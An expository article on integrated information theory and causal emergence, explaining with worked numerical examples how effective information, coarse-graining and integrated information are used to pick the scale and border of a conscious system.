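# Integrated information theory and causal emergence: at which scale of a system is consciousness found?

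## The question and the two theories

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi put forward in 2004. Consciousness here means experience of any kind, such as seeing a colour or feeling a toothache, which a person has while awake or dreaming but not in dreamless sleep. Causal emergence is a theory of causation that Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi published in 2013, when all three worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A scientist can describe the same brain at many scales, and a theory of consciousness has to give a reason for preferring one of them. Both theories bear on this problem.

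When a person hears a kettle begin to whistle, a physiologist could describe what happens in the brain as ion channels (pores in the membranes of nerve cells) opening and closing. The physiologist could also describe it as neurons firing or staying silent, as a pattern of activity across minicolumns (clusters of around a hundred neurons in the cortex), or as a rise in activity in a few large regions. The timescale can vary too, since the physiologist could record a new state every millisecond or treat a whole second as one state. All these descriptions are true of the same brain. Yet the person has one experience of the whistle, and presumably not a separate one for the channels, the neurons and the regions.

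*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the current statement of the theory, by Albantakis and her co-workers, lists candidate scales from brain regions down through neurons and molecules to quarks, and from minutes down to microseconds. Neuroscientists mostly use whichever scale their instruments measure. Hoel objected to this in his doctoral dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), arguing that a neural event can look rich in information or empty of it depending on the scale of measurement.

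The speed of experience offers a clue. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi pointed out that nobody can speed up their experience to follow a film played a hundred times too fast. He cited evidence that a full sensory experience takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to form and that a single conscious moment lasts no longer than two or three seconds. Ion channels work much faster than that. The right account should explain why experience has the timescale it does.

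### Border and scale

Which parts of the brain belong to the seat of consciousness is a separate question from how finely to divide those parts. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet a person who loses it loses very little consciousness. So the seat of consciousness can't simply include every neuron in the brain.

Tononi's example was a digital camera. A sensor chip with a million light detectors can enter 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different states, but no detector affects any other. If the chip were cut into a million pieces, each piece would work exactly as before. An observer may call the chip one thing, but nothing in how it works makes it one, so Tononi drew the border by causal influence among the parts.

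Suppose everyone agreed that the border enclosed the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Researchers could still disagree about scale, such as whether the working parts are neurons or minicolumns, and whether a part's state lasts one millisecond or a hundred. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi treated scale and the border as separate questions in their 2013 paper, which forms the first chapter of Hoel's dissertation. For scale they asked "does the macro beat the micro?" and for the border they asked "is the whole more than its parts?"

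The two questions are linked in practice. How strongly two parts affect one another depends on what counts as a part, so a border that looks natural when the parts are neurons may not when they are minicolumns. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, allow one conscious system to contain units of different sizes, so some might be single neurons and others groups of neurons.

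### Tools the theories share

Both theories start from units and their states. A unit is any part of a system that an experimenter can set to a state and then observe, such as a neuron that fires or stays silent. The microscale is the finest description in use, and a macroscale is any coarser description built from it. Comolatti and Hoel (2025) note in *Consilience in Causation* that the microscale need not be the bottom level of physics, and that in neuroscience it may be the scale of synapses, the junctions between neurons.

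The next step is to write down what each state leads to. Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, gives the example of a light switch and a faulty bulb, which flickers off 20 per cent of the time when the switch is up:

| Switch set to | Probability that the bulb is then on | Probability that the bulb is then off |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Down | 0 | 1 |

This is a transition probability matrix with two states on each side. Each row belongs to one present state and adds up to 1. In a brain, or any system that acts on itself, the rows and columns list the same states, because the system's next state becomes its present state a moment later. Such tables grow very fast as units are added. Four two-state units have 16 joint states and need a 16-by-16 table, and forty units would need about a trillion rows. This is why nearly all exact calculations in this field are for systems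 of a handful of units.

The numbers in the table have to come from intervention, which means setting the system to a state from outside and seeing what follows. Observation alone can suggest causal relations that don't exist. In another example from The Intrinsic Perspective, swimwear sales in June predict air conditioner sales in July, but handing out swimwear would not sell more air conditioners. Observation can also miss causal relations that do exist. If a unit copies its own last state and starts in state 1, it stays there forever, so an observer never learns that state 0 would have led to 0. An experimenter can learn this by setting the unit to each state in turn. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for interventions, the do-operator, in which do(switch = up) means that someone put the switch up, regardless of what would otherwise have moved it.

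To fill in the whole table, the experimenter sets the system to each possible state. Both theories give each state equal weight, much as a randomised trial assigns patients to treatments regardless of which they would have chosen. Critics dispute this equal weighting, and much of the later discussion depends on it.

Two properties of the finished table matter to both theories. Determinism is how certainly the present state fixes the next one. The "down" row of the switch is fully deterministic and the "up" row is not. Degeneracy is the extent to which different present states lead to the same next state. If the bulb were broken and stayed dark in both positions, the table would be fully deterministic and completely degenerate. The switch would make no difference, and nobody could work out its position from the bulb.

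Two rows of the table can be identical without any degeneracy. If each position of the switch left the bulb on half the time, the rows would match only because both outcomes are random. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi attribute that kind of overlap to a lack of determinism and set the degeneracy of a purely random system at zero. Causal relations are strongest when determinism is high and degeneracy is low. At the extreme, every state leads to one next state that no other state leads to, so the table also shows which state came before.

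A macroscale can score better on both measures than the microscale underneath it. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel gives the example of two groups of ten neurons, A and B. When a neuron in A fires, it usually makes one of several neurons in B fire, but which one is unpredictable. If six neurons fire in A, about six will fire in B, but which six is close to random. The exact pattern in A is therefore a poor predictor of the exact pattern in B, but the number of neurons firing in A predicts the number firing in B quite reliably.

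Counting the active neurons in this way is coarse-graining, which means treating several microstates as one macrostate. There are 210 ways for six neurons out of ten to fire, and the count merges them all. Temperature similarly groups together many different motions of molecules. Hoel (2016) points out in *When the map is better than the territory* that an action potential, the electrical pulse of a neuron, also groups together many different openings of ion channels. Coarse-graining also works over time, when several short steps are treated as one long one.

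To set group A to the macrostate "six", the experimenter imposes each of the 210 patterns equally often and averages the results. The macroscale table therefore follows entirely from the microscale table, with no extra law or force. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Both theories accept it but reject the common inference that all causation must therefore occur at the microscale.

The 2013 paper limits coarse-graining to groupings that ignore which unit is in which state. Take two units, each in state 0 or 1. The pair can be called "on" when both are 1 and "off" otherwise, but it cannot be called "on" whenever the first unit is 1, because that requires telling the units apart. This limit makes sense for molecules in a gas but not for a neuron, which is not an average of its membrane, its nucleus and its stores of transmitter.

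Black-boxing handles such cases by treating several units as one, whose state depends only on certain of its parts, typically its output. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, evaluated each box by its inputs and outputs and ignored the mechanisms inside that connect them. This allows a grouping that the 2013 rules forbade, because a pair that counts as "on" whenever its first unit is 1 is a small black box. Tononi told Quanta Magazine that black-boxing was "the truly general form of causal emergence". Each additional way of building macroscales adds candidates to the search, which increases the chance of finding a macroscale that scores higher than the microscale.

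### A shared history

In the 2004 paper that founded integrated information theory, Tononi proposed that consciousness is the capacity of a system to integrate information. To measure this capacity, he divided the system in two at the point where the halves affect each other least, and calculated how much they still affect each other. He called this quantity Φ, and called a set of units that integrates information as a whole a complex.

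Tononi measured the influence of one half on the other with effective information, which he had introduced a few years earlier. It is how much information the next state gives about the present one when an experimenter has imposed every possible present state equally often. He expected Φ to peak at a particular scale. For the brain, he thought minicolumns were more likely than single neurons, and that whole brain areas were much too coarse. He expected the time step to be somewhere between tens and hundreds of milliseconds.

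That was a conjecture, and no calculation across scales supported it. The 2004 theory also did not yet require a single border, since Tononi allowed complexes to overlap and one unit to belong to several. Later versions added the exclusion postulate, IIT's rule that a conscious system has one definite border and one definite grain (the theory's word for scale).

Hoel arrived in Madison as a doctoral student in 2010, and Tononi set him to work on how information varies with scale. According to Hoel's dissertation, nobody had yet calculated integrated information at more than one scale of the same system. The 2013 paper set integration aside and measured only the effective information of a whole system. It showed in small simulated networks that effective information can be higher at a macroscale than at the microscale, a gain that Hoel and his coauthors called causal emergence. Marshall joined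 them for *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016), which returned to integrated information and its requirements that a system be irreducible to its parts and have a definite border. *Can the macro beat the micro?* showed that integrated information can also peak at a macroscale when the units are noisy or degenerate.

The work then divided. Hoel moved to Columbia University and developed causal emergence as a general theory, starting by comparing macroscales to the codes engineers use to correct errors on a noisy line. The Wisconsin group added black-boxing and rebuilt IIT's mathematics. By April 2026, Marshall and colleagues had adapted the search across scales to the current version of IIT.

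In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaced much of his earlier theory. He criticized the 2013 version for picking out one scale and ignoring the rest. In the new version, each scale counts for whatever causal contribution it adds to the scales below it, so several scales of one system may matter. A journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, followed in January 2026.

### How far the theories compete

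IIT and causal emergence are only partly rival answers to the question about the kettle, because they are different kinds of theory.

IIT is a theory of consciousness that uses a form of causal emergence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, its proponents hold that integrated information is identical to experience, rather than something that merely accompanies or produces it. They identify the conscious system by finding the border and scale at which integrated information is greatest. If causal power could never be greater at a macroscale, that search would always end at the finest units available, and never at larger ones such as minicolumns. Marshall and colleagues make this point and add that the need to find macroscales with greater causal power partly motivated the first theory of causal emergence. They nonetheless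 deny that IIT is an emergentist theory.

Causal emergence is a theory of causation, and it also applies to things that nobody thinks are conscious. Researchers have used it on gene networks and on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. To make it an account of consciousness, one must add a premise, roughly that experience belongs to the scale, or scales, where causation takes place. One can accept all of Hoel's mathematics and reject that premise, or accept the mathematics and follow IIT, as Tononi and Albantakis did when they helped write it. According to Closer To Truth's *Hoel's Causal Emergence*, Hoel himself defends IIT, though in a comment on The Intrinsic Perspective he called integrated information "merely another measure of causation".

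The two theories conflict once someone bases an account of consciousness on effective information. One point of conflict is where the border of the conscious system lies. Hoel uses effective information to compare descriptions of a system that has already been chosen, so the measure provides no rule for deciding whether the cerebellum is included. An account of consciousness based on it would have to get that rule from somewhere else, whereas IIT has one.

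The two theories also disagree about the number of scales. In 2013 Hoel and his coauthors agreed that causation in a given system happens at only one level, and that a macroscale that beats the microscale displaces it. IIT still includes this claim, but Hoel has dropped it. If neurons, minicolumns and regions each add something to the causal workings of the brain, as the 2025 theory allows, then facts about causation alone will not identify one of them as the scale of the person's experience of the whistle. A defender of IIT needs other grounds for a single scale, and the available ones come from experience. IIT's proponents take experience to be definite, meaning that it has certain contents and no others, and flows at one speed.

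## Causal emergence: how it finds the scales that do causal work

Comparing scales requires a measure that applies to any description of a system, however fine or coarse. The 2013 theory uses the effective information of a whole system as it acts on itself from one moment to the next.

### Effective information

Effective information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of n equally likely states takes log₂ n bits, so two states take one bit, four take two and eight take three. When some outcomes are likelier than others, the uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome.

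To find the effective information (EI) of a system, an experimenter sets it to each of its n states equally often and records what follows. Someone who doesn't know which state the experimenter imposed will be uncertain about the next one. Someone who does know will usually be less uncertain. EI is the average difference between the two:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state imposed)

Here H is entropy and the vertical bar means "given". The same number measures how much the next state reveals about the state the experimenter imposed.

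The faulty light switch leaves the bulb on 80 per cent of the time when it is up and never when it is down. Half the interventions put the switch up, so the bulb is on 40 per cent of the time overall, which gives 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the bulb. Knowing the switch's position reduces that uncertainty to 0.72 bits when it is up and zero when it is down, an average of 0.36. EI is the difference, 0.61 bits, the same figure as in The Intrinsic Perspective. A switch that always worked would have an EI of 1 bit.

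EI can be low because effects are random or because different states have the same effect. Hoel and his coauthors separated these by comparing each entropy with its highest possible value, log₂ n:

determinism = 1 − H(next state | state imposed) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when each state has a single possible successor and 0 when every state is an equally likely successor. Degeneracy is 0 when the interventions spread the system evenly over all its states and 1 when they all lead to the same state. Determinism minus degeneracy is the effectiveness of the system, and

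EI = effectiveness × log₂ n

The faulty switch has a determinism of 0.64 and a degeneracy of 0.03, so its effectiveness is 0.61. It has two states, so log₂ n is 1 and its EI is also 0.61.

The factor log₂ n is the size of the system. Hoel illustrates it with a dial that has 256 positions and controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. The dial and an ordinary working switch both have an effectiveness of 1, but the dial scores 8 bits and the switch scores 1 bit. The dial offers more alternatives, and each has a different effect on the bulb.

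### A four-state example

Hoel's 2017 paper *When the map is better than the territory* uses a system small enough to work through by hand. It has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves to A, B or C at random, and from D it always returns to D.

| State imposed | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
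| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter imposes each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about the next state is therefore 2 bits, and the degeneracy is zero. The next state is certain after D, but after A, B or C there are three equally likely next states, which leaves log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty. The experimenter imposes A, B or C three-quarters of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits. EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits, and effectiveness is 0.41.

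We can treat A, B and C as one macrostate. To impose it, the experimenter sets the system to A, B and C equally often and averages the results. The system always ends up in A, B or C, so the macrostate always leads to itself.

| Macrostate imposed | Next: A, B or C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

Effectiveness is now 1 and the size is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so EI is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than at the microscale, and the difference is the system's causal emergence.

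Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, including the one that leaves every state separate, and ten of these have lower EI than the microscale. Pairing A with B and C with D, for example, gives only 0.08 bits, because the second pair combines a state that can change with one that doesn't. The 2013 procedure searches all the groupings its rules permit and picks the one with the highest EI.

The 2013 paper also splits the change in EI into a gain and a loss. The gain is the rise in effectiveness multiplied by the size of the macroscale, here (1 − 0.41) × 1 = 0.59 bits. The loss is the reduction in size multiplied by the effectiveness of the microscale, here (2 − 1) × 0.41 = 0.41 bits. A macroscale always has fewer states than the microscale, so there is always a loss, and causal emergence occurs only if the gain is larger.

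In this system the whole gain comes from removing randomness, but Hoel also gives a version with no randomness, in which A, B and C all lead to A, and D leads to D. Determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.59, so effectiveness is again 0.41 and EI 0.81 bits. Grouping A, B and C again raises EI to 1 bit.

A network in the 2013 paper amounts to three copies of this second version. Its six units form three pairs in a ring, and a unit turns on only if both units in the preceding pair were on. A pair therefore has the same effect on the next pair whether both its units are off or just one is on. EI is 2.43 bits, three times 0.81, and treating each pair as one unit with two states raises it to 3 bits. Hoel and his coauthors also built a network of four units that respond unreliably to their inputs. Grouping these units in pairs raised EI from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, and 91 per cent of the gain in effectiveness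 came from reducing noise.

Grouping time steps works the same way. The 2013 paper describes two units that send and respond to bursts lasting two time steps. EI was 0.16 bits over a single step, because one step captures only half of a burst. Treating two steps as one and distinguishing only "burst" from "no burst" raised EI to 2 bits.

### Where the extra bits come from

The gain is consistent with supervenience, the macroscale's dependence on the microscale. Averaging three rows and adding three columns of the four-state table gives the two-state table, but the four-state table cannot be derived from the two-state table. The microscale is also still more detailed, since only the four-state table gives the probability of finding the system in B rather than C.

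The macroscale has a higher EI because it leaves out choices that make no difference. Imposing A rather than B doesn't change what happens next, but at the microscale they count as separate interventions, which lowers the average. At the macroscale the only choice is whether to impose D, and that choice completely determines the next macrostate.

Leaving out those choices also changes how often the experimenter imposes each microstate. In the microscale calculation, every state had a weight of a quarter. When the two macrostates have equal weight, D has a weight of a half, and A, B and C have a sixth each. Applying these weights to the original four-state table also gives exactly 1 bit, so the whole gain of 0.19 bits comes from the change of weights. Critics have therefore focused on the rule that the states at each scale get equal weights. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel replies that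 without this rule, one would have to count the atoms in a light switch to measure its effect on a bulb.

The microscale's score can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the wandering group had 999 states instead of three, the grouped description would still score 1 bit, but the microscale would score only about 0.01 bits, because nearly every intervention would have the same effect.

But in some systems, grouping can never raise EI. Hoel showed that this happens whenever the rows of the table are reorderings of one another and so are the columns. Equal weights on the microstates then already give the highest possible EI. The extreme case is a system in which each state always leads to one particular state, and no two states lead to the same one.

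If the most basic physics were like that, causal emergence would not occur at the bottom. Hoel leaves this open, but adds that every real system short of the whole universe receives noise from outside. Scientists who study neurons or cells would therefore still find microscales that a macroscale could beat. Some causal emergence may thus reflect where scientists draw a system's boundary as well as how the system works.

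### Macroscales as codes

To explain how a less detailed description can yield more bits, Hoel used a result from Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in the 1940s. Shannon studied noisy channels, such as telephone lines, which sometimes turn one signal into another. He showed that a sender can still transmit reliably, up to a maximum rate called the channel's capacity, by choosing which signals to use and how often.

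A table of transition probabilities has the same form as the table that describes a noisy channel. The states an experimenter imposes are the signals sent, and the states that follow are the signals received. A microscale code for the four-state system gives each state its own pair of binary digits (00, 01, 10 and 11), so it can send twelve digits in only six transitions. On average, however, about a third of the digits will arrive wrong, because the system scrambles A, B and C and so loses 1.19 of the 2 bits sent at each step.

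In the macroscale code, A, B and C all stand for 0, and D stands for 1. This code carries one digit per transition, so the same message takes twelve transitions, but Hoel points out that all twelve digits arrive correctly. The channel's capacity is one bit per transition, so no code could reliably send the message faster. On this view, a macroscale is an error-correcting code, because many microstates stand for the same thing and random movement among them causes no errors.

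Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any description of the system can reach. It can't exceed the channel capacity of the microscale table, because a change of description only changes the weights on the microstates. It gets closer to that limit as more kinds of description are allowed. When Hoel allowed coarse-graining, black-boxing and fixed starting states together in a simulated network of eight units, the best EI came close to the channel capacity.

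This freedom can let a macroscale score a higher EI by omitting most of what the system does, because EI measures how tightly causes and effects are linked within a description. In one of Hoel's examples, six of eight states each lead at random to any of the eight, and the other two each lead to themselves. The full system has an EI of 0.63 bits. A description that leaves out the six random states has an EI of 1 bit, though it covers only a quarter of the states.

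### Causal Emergence 2.0

In 2025 Hoel rebuilt the theory on two simpler quantities, which he argues lie behind the many measures of causation that philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have proposed. One is sufficiency, the probability that an effect e follows a cause c. The other is necessity, which is high when e seldom occurs without c:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | some state other than c)

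In the four-state system, B follows A a third of the time, so the sufficiency of A for B is 0.33. B also follows B a third of the time and C a third of the time, but it never follows D. The average probability of B from the three states other than A is therefore 2/9, so the necessity of A for B is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. D is fully sufficient and fully necessary for D.

Hoel uses a thermostat as an everyday example. The room's temperature is necessary for a reading of 20°C, but the exact arrangement of the air molecules is not, because countless other arrangements would produce the same reading.

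Determinism measures sufficiency across a whole table, and degeneracy measures the lack of necessity across it. Causal Emergence 2.0 scores each scale by adding determinism to one minus degeneracy, then subtracting 1 so that the score lies between 0 and 1. The score therefore equals determinism minus degeneracy, which is the effectiveness of the 2013 theory. The new theory drops the earlier theory's factor for size.

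To show what the size factor could hide, Hoel built a system of eight states in two groups of four, in which each state leads at random to a member of its own group. Each microstate has four equally likely successors out of eight, so effectiveness is ⅓ and EI is ⅓ × 3 = 1 bit. Treating each group as one macrostate raises effectiveness to 1 but cuts the size factor to 1 bit, so EI is still 1 bit. Under the 2013 theory there is therefore no causal emergence, although the two groups clearly give a more orderly description of the system. The 2025 score, by contrast, rises from ⅓ to 1 when the states are grouped.

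Without size, however, the 256-position dial and the two-position switch have the same score, and in 2017 Hoel used this pair to argue that effectiveness alone misses a crucial causal difference. In 2025 he replied that size is unnecessary when researchers compare all the scales of one system, and that they can bring it back to pick out a single detailed scale. This works for comparing scales within a system, but it doesn't help anyone compare the causal workings of two different systems.

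The new theory moves from the microscale to a macroscale in steps, and each step merges some states of the scale before it. Hoel calls such a series a path. Each scale on the path gets credit for whatever it adds to the score of the previous scale, and the total gain is the system's causal emergence. For the four-state system, one path merges A with B and then adds C:

| Scale | Determinism | Degeneracy | Score | Gain |
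|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | (start) |
| A and B merged | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C merged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

The total gain is 0.59.

The path ends at the macroscale with the highest score or, if several are tied, at the one that merges the fewest states. Hoel takes the longest path to that endpoint so that every intermediate scale is counted. He also checks that each grouping accurately represents how the system behaves over time. He starts an imaginary walker in each state, compares its movements in the microscale and macroscale tables over five time steps, and discards the grouping if they differ at all.

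Hoel's main example has eight states, four of which share the same random successors, as A, B and C do in the smaller system. The microscale scores 0.66. The score rises as the path merges the four states and reaches 1 once they form a single macrostate, a gain of 0.33 (the figures are rounded). The plotted path continues past the endpoint that his rule would pick, but the later merges don't raise the score.

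### Emergent complexity

Once each scale has its own credit, a researcher can ask whether the credit is concentrated at one scale or spread over many. Hoel calls the spread emergent complexity. To calculate it, he divides the gain at each step by the total gain, which gives a set of shares p that add up to 1, and then takes their entropy:

emergent complexity = sum over all steps of p × log₂(1/p)

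Emergent complexity is 0 when one step provides the whole gain and log₂ L when all L steps on the path provide equal gains. The calculation excludes the microscale's own score. In the four-state system, the two steps provide 29 and 71 per cent of the gain, so emergent complexity is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1.

Hoel compared two eight-state systems that both end up merged into two groups of four. In the first, all the states within a group behave alike. Of its total score of 0.41, the final scale adds 0.18 and the microscale 0.14, so he calls the system top-heavy. Its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the other three, which creates a useful intermediate scale where those three have merged but the odd state remains separate. This system's emergent complexity is 2.07 bits. The maximum is 2.58 bits for a path of six steps, the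 number of merges needed to go from eight states to two.

The system with the higher emergent complexity has less causal emergence, with a total gain of only 0.13. Emergent complexity has to be read alongside the total gain because it measures only how evenly the gain is spread. A system whose macroscales add almost nothing could still have a high value.

### From one winning scale to many contributors

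The 2013 rule that causation happens at only one level came from an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the microscale accounts for everything that happens, Kim reasoned, a macroscale cause of the same event would be redundant. Hoel and his coauthors kept the rule but used EI to identify the level. In the four-state system the macroscale has the higher EI, so under this rule causation happens there and not at the microscale.

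By 2025 Hoel found this result hard to defend, especially when a macrostate groups states that really differ. His 2017 paper contains an example with eight states. Seven each have their own pattern of possible successors, and the eighth leads only to itself. The description with the highest EI groups the seven into one macrostate. Under the 2013 rule, the differences among them would then have no causal role, even though an experimenter could detect them.

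In Causal Emergence 2.0, the contributions of different scales add up. In the four-state system, the microscale contributes 0.41 to the final score of 1, the intermediate scale 0.17 and the top scale 0.42. No scale displaces another, though the microscale's contribution can be very small. Hoel compares a single scale to a flat slice through a solid object. The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, describes scales that "irreducibly contribute" to a system's causal workings. "Irreducibly" applies to the gain in score, since every macroscale table can still be derived from the microscale table.

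Later work kept the search for the highest EI but also required the macrostates to predict the microstates to a set accuracy, as described in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), which treats the 2013 theory as a special case of a broader mathematical framework. This approach still picks one scale, but it rules out scales that achieve a high EI by discarding too much detail.

The four-state table is the same in 2013 and 2025, and both theories give its grouped description the top score. They differ over whether the top score excludes the other scales, so the change from one scale to many does not depend on any new discovery about the systems.

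### Beyond a single path

The credit for each scale depends on the path, and a system usually has more than one. In the four-state system, a path could equally well begin by merging B with C, or A with C. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, remove this dependence by considering every possible grouping at once. A grouping's credit is its score minus the highest score among the finer groupings that lead up to it. They keep only the groupings with positive credit and call these the emergent hierarchy.

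For the four-state system, five of the fifteen groupings remain: the microscale (0.41), the three groupings that merge two of the wandering states (0.17 each) and the one that merges all three (0.42). These credits add up to about 1.35, although no scale can score more than 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the credits generally don't add up to the maximum score and suggest that a method from game theory for dividing a total among players might fix this. For now, it is safer to read each credit as the improvement a scale makes than as its share of the system's causation.

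The method recovers groupings that a person would pick by eye. One example system has five states: a starting state, two states that form a cycle and two states where the system ends up. Only five of its 52 possible groupings receive credit, and the grouping into start, cycle and end receives the most. In a six-state system, the microscale scored 0.63, an arbitrary grouping into three macrostates scored 0.13, and a grouping that paired the states sensibly scored 0.84.

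Considering all groupings also changes how Jansma and Hoel measure complexity. They average the spread of credit over every path through the hierarchy. They also measure how much credit varies among groupings at the same level, meaning those with the same number of states. A system counts as most complex when credit is spread across many levels but varies within each level.

To see which systems score highest, they built networks of 40 states in which each new state attaches to existing ones. Credit was concentrated near the microscale when new states had a weak preference for well-connected ones, and moved towards the coarsest scales when the preference was strong. Complexity peaked in between, near the preference strength that produces a scale-free network, in which a few states have very many connections and most have few. These results come from artificial networks, with five samples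 at each setting, and don't yet show anything about brains.

Jansma and Hoel also designed systems in which only one macroscale contributes to causal emergence. They used rings of states, in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to the next. Merging part of a ring doesn't simplify these transitions, but merging the whole ring creates a single macrostate that always leads to itself, which sharply raises the score. In one such system, with seven states and 877 possible groupings, a single macroscale produced the entire gain. The 2013 theory predicted a single winning macroscale wherever causal emergence occurs, but here it is a special case that Jansma and Hoel had to build in.

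One limitation of these results is that Jansma and Hoel no longer discarded groupings that misrepresent how the system behaves over time. They report that discarding them made no significant difference, but they did not show the data. Another is that they assumed the whole transition table was known in advance. The largest systems they analysed had 40 states, fewer than the 64 states of six neurons that can each be on or off.

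## Integrated information theory: how it fixes a border and a scale

Integrated information theory uses a single number to settle both a system's border and its scale, whereas causal emergence takes the border as given. The number is called system integrated information and written φ_s (φ is the Greek letter phi). It measures how much a set of units, in its current state, affects itself as a whole rather than as a collection of separate parts.

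### From experience to physical requirements

IIT's proponents begin with experience rather than the brain. They look for properties that every conceivable experience must have, which they call axioms. The first axiom is that experience exists, because doubting it is itself an experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* adds five more axioms and pairs each with a postulate, a requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious.

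| Axiom | Claim about experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is experience | Its units can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | Experience exists for the one who has it | Its units have causes and effects within the system |
| Information | Each experience is specific | Its current state has a particular cause and a particular effect |
| Integration | Each experience is a single whole | That cause and effect depend on all the units together |
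| Exclusion | Each experience is definite | It has one set of units, at one grain |
| Composition | Each experience has a structure | Its subsets have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

Suppose a person wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience is a single whole, because they don't experience the left half of the scene separately from the right half. It is also definite, because it includes the wall in front of them but not the wall behind their head.

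In IIT, a property counts as an axiom only if nobody can conceive of an experience without it. Most experiences involve space, the passage of time and a sense of self, but IIT's proponents don't count these as axioms because people can imagine experiences that lack them, and because dreams, meditation and drugs can apparently produce such experiences.

The step from axioms to postulates is what Albantakis and her co-workers call an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. They also use "physical" in a narrow sense, in which a thing exists physically if it can both affect something and be affected. This is why every postulate is about causes and effects.

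The calculation of φ_s uses every postulate except composition. Researchers apply composition after they have found the conscious system, to describe what its experience is like. They add up the integrated information of the system's subsets and of the overlaps between them to get a separate quantity, capital Φ. In IIT, Φ is the amount of consciousness in the system identified using φ_s.

### The cause and the effect of a state

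A system of two units, X and Y, can illustrate the calculation. Each unit is on or off. At every step, X copies Y's last state with 90 per cent reliability, and Y copies X's last state with 80 per cent reliability. Both units are now on.

The calculation begins with the effect of this state on the system's own next state. The probability that both units will be on next is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An experimenter who imposed all four states equally often would see that outcome a quarter of the time, so 0.25 is its probability by chance. IIT combines the two figures in a measure called intrinsic difference:

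effect information = P(effect | state) × log₂ [P(effect | state) / P(effect)]

Here the value is 0.72 × log₂(0.72 / 0.25), or 1.10 intrinsic bits (ibits). The logarithm measures how far the current state raises the probability of the effect above chance. The factor 0.72, called selectivity, measures how far the current state concentrates probability on that outcome. "Both on" counts as the effect of the current state because no other next state scores higher.

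The cause is the past state that scores highest on a similar formula:

cause information = P(cause | state) × log₂ [P(state | cause) / P(state)]

If all four past states were equally likely to begin with, the probability that both units were on at the previous step is also 0.72. The cause information is therefore also 1.10 ibits.

This measure differs from effective information (EI) because of selectivity. A single unit that copies itself perfectly has 1 bit of EI and 1 ibit of effect information. Adding a second unit that behaves at random leaves the EI of the pair at 1 bit, but the effect information falls to half an ibit, because the current state now leads to either of two next states with equal probability. In IIT, units that only add noise weaken a system.

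Degeneracy also reduces the score because it makes the cause less certain. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, began with four deterministic units whose cause and effect information were both 4 ibits. When they made one unit follow its rule only 60 per cent of the time, both values fell to 1.95. When they instead gave two units the same rule, the system stayed deterministic, but two past states could now lead to the current one, so cause information fell to 1.5 ibits and effect information to 3.

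All these values belong to one state of one system, whereas EI averages over all states. The deterministic version of the four-state system in Hoel's 2017 paper illustrates the difference. In it, A, B and C all lead to A, and D leads to D. Two units behave this way if each turns on only when both were on. In state A both units are off, in B and C one is on and one is off, and in D both are on. The system's EI is the same in every state, but its φ_s depends on the state, as the next step of the calculation shows.

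The random version of the four-state system can't be built from two such units. IIT assumes that, given the present state, each unit's next state is independent of the others'. Under this assumption, two units moving at random among A, B and C would sometimes land in D.

### The cut that matters least

Integration requires the cause and effect to depend on the whole system. To test this, a researcher cuts connections between parts and replaces each one with noise, so that the receiving unit responds as if the sender were on or off with equal probability. The loss is the intrinsic difference between the intact system and the cut one. The effect side of the X and Y system gives these results:

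| Connection cut | Probability that both units are on next | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y to X | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| X to Y | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

The cut from X to Y has the lowest loss per connection, so it is the system's minimum partition. The full loss across that cut is 0.49 ibits on both the effect side and the cause side. When the two sides differ, φ_s is the smaller value.

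Albantakis and her co-workers justify these choices with their principle of minimal existence, that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". They compare a system to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Dividing by the number of connections makes the comparison between cuts fair. Without it, cutting one unit off from a large system would usually cause the smallest loss simply because it severed the fewest connections.

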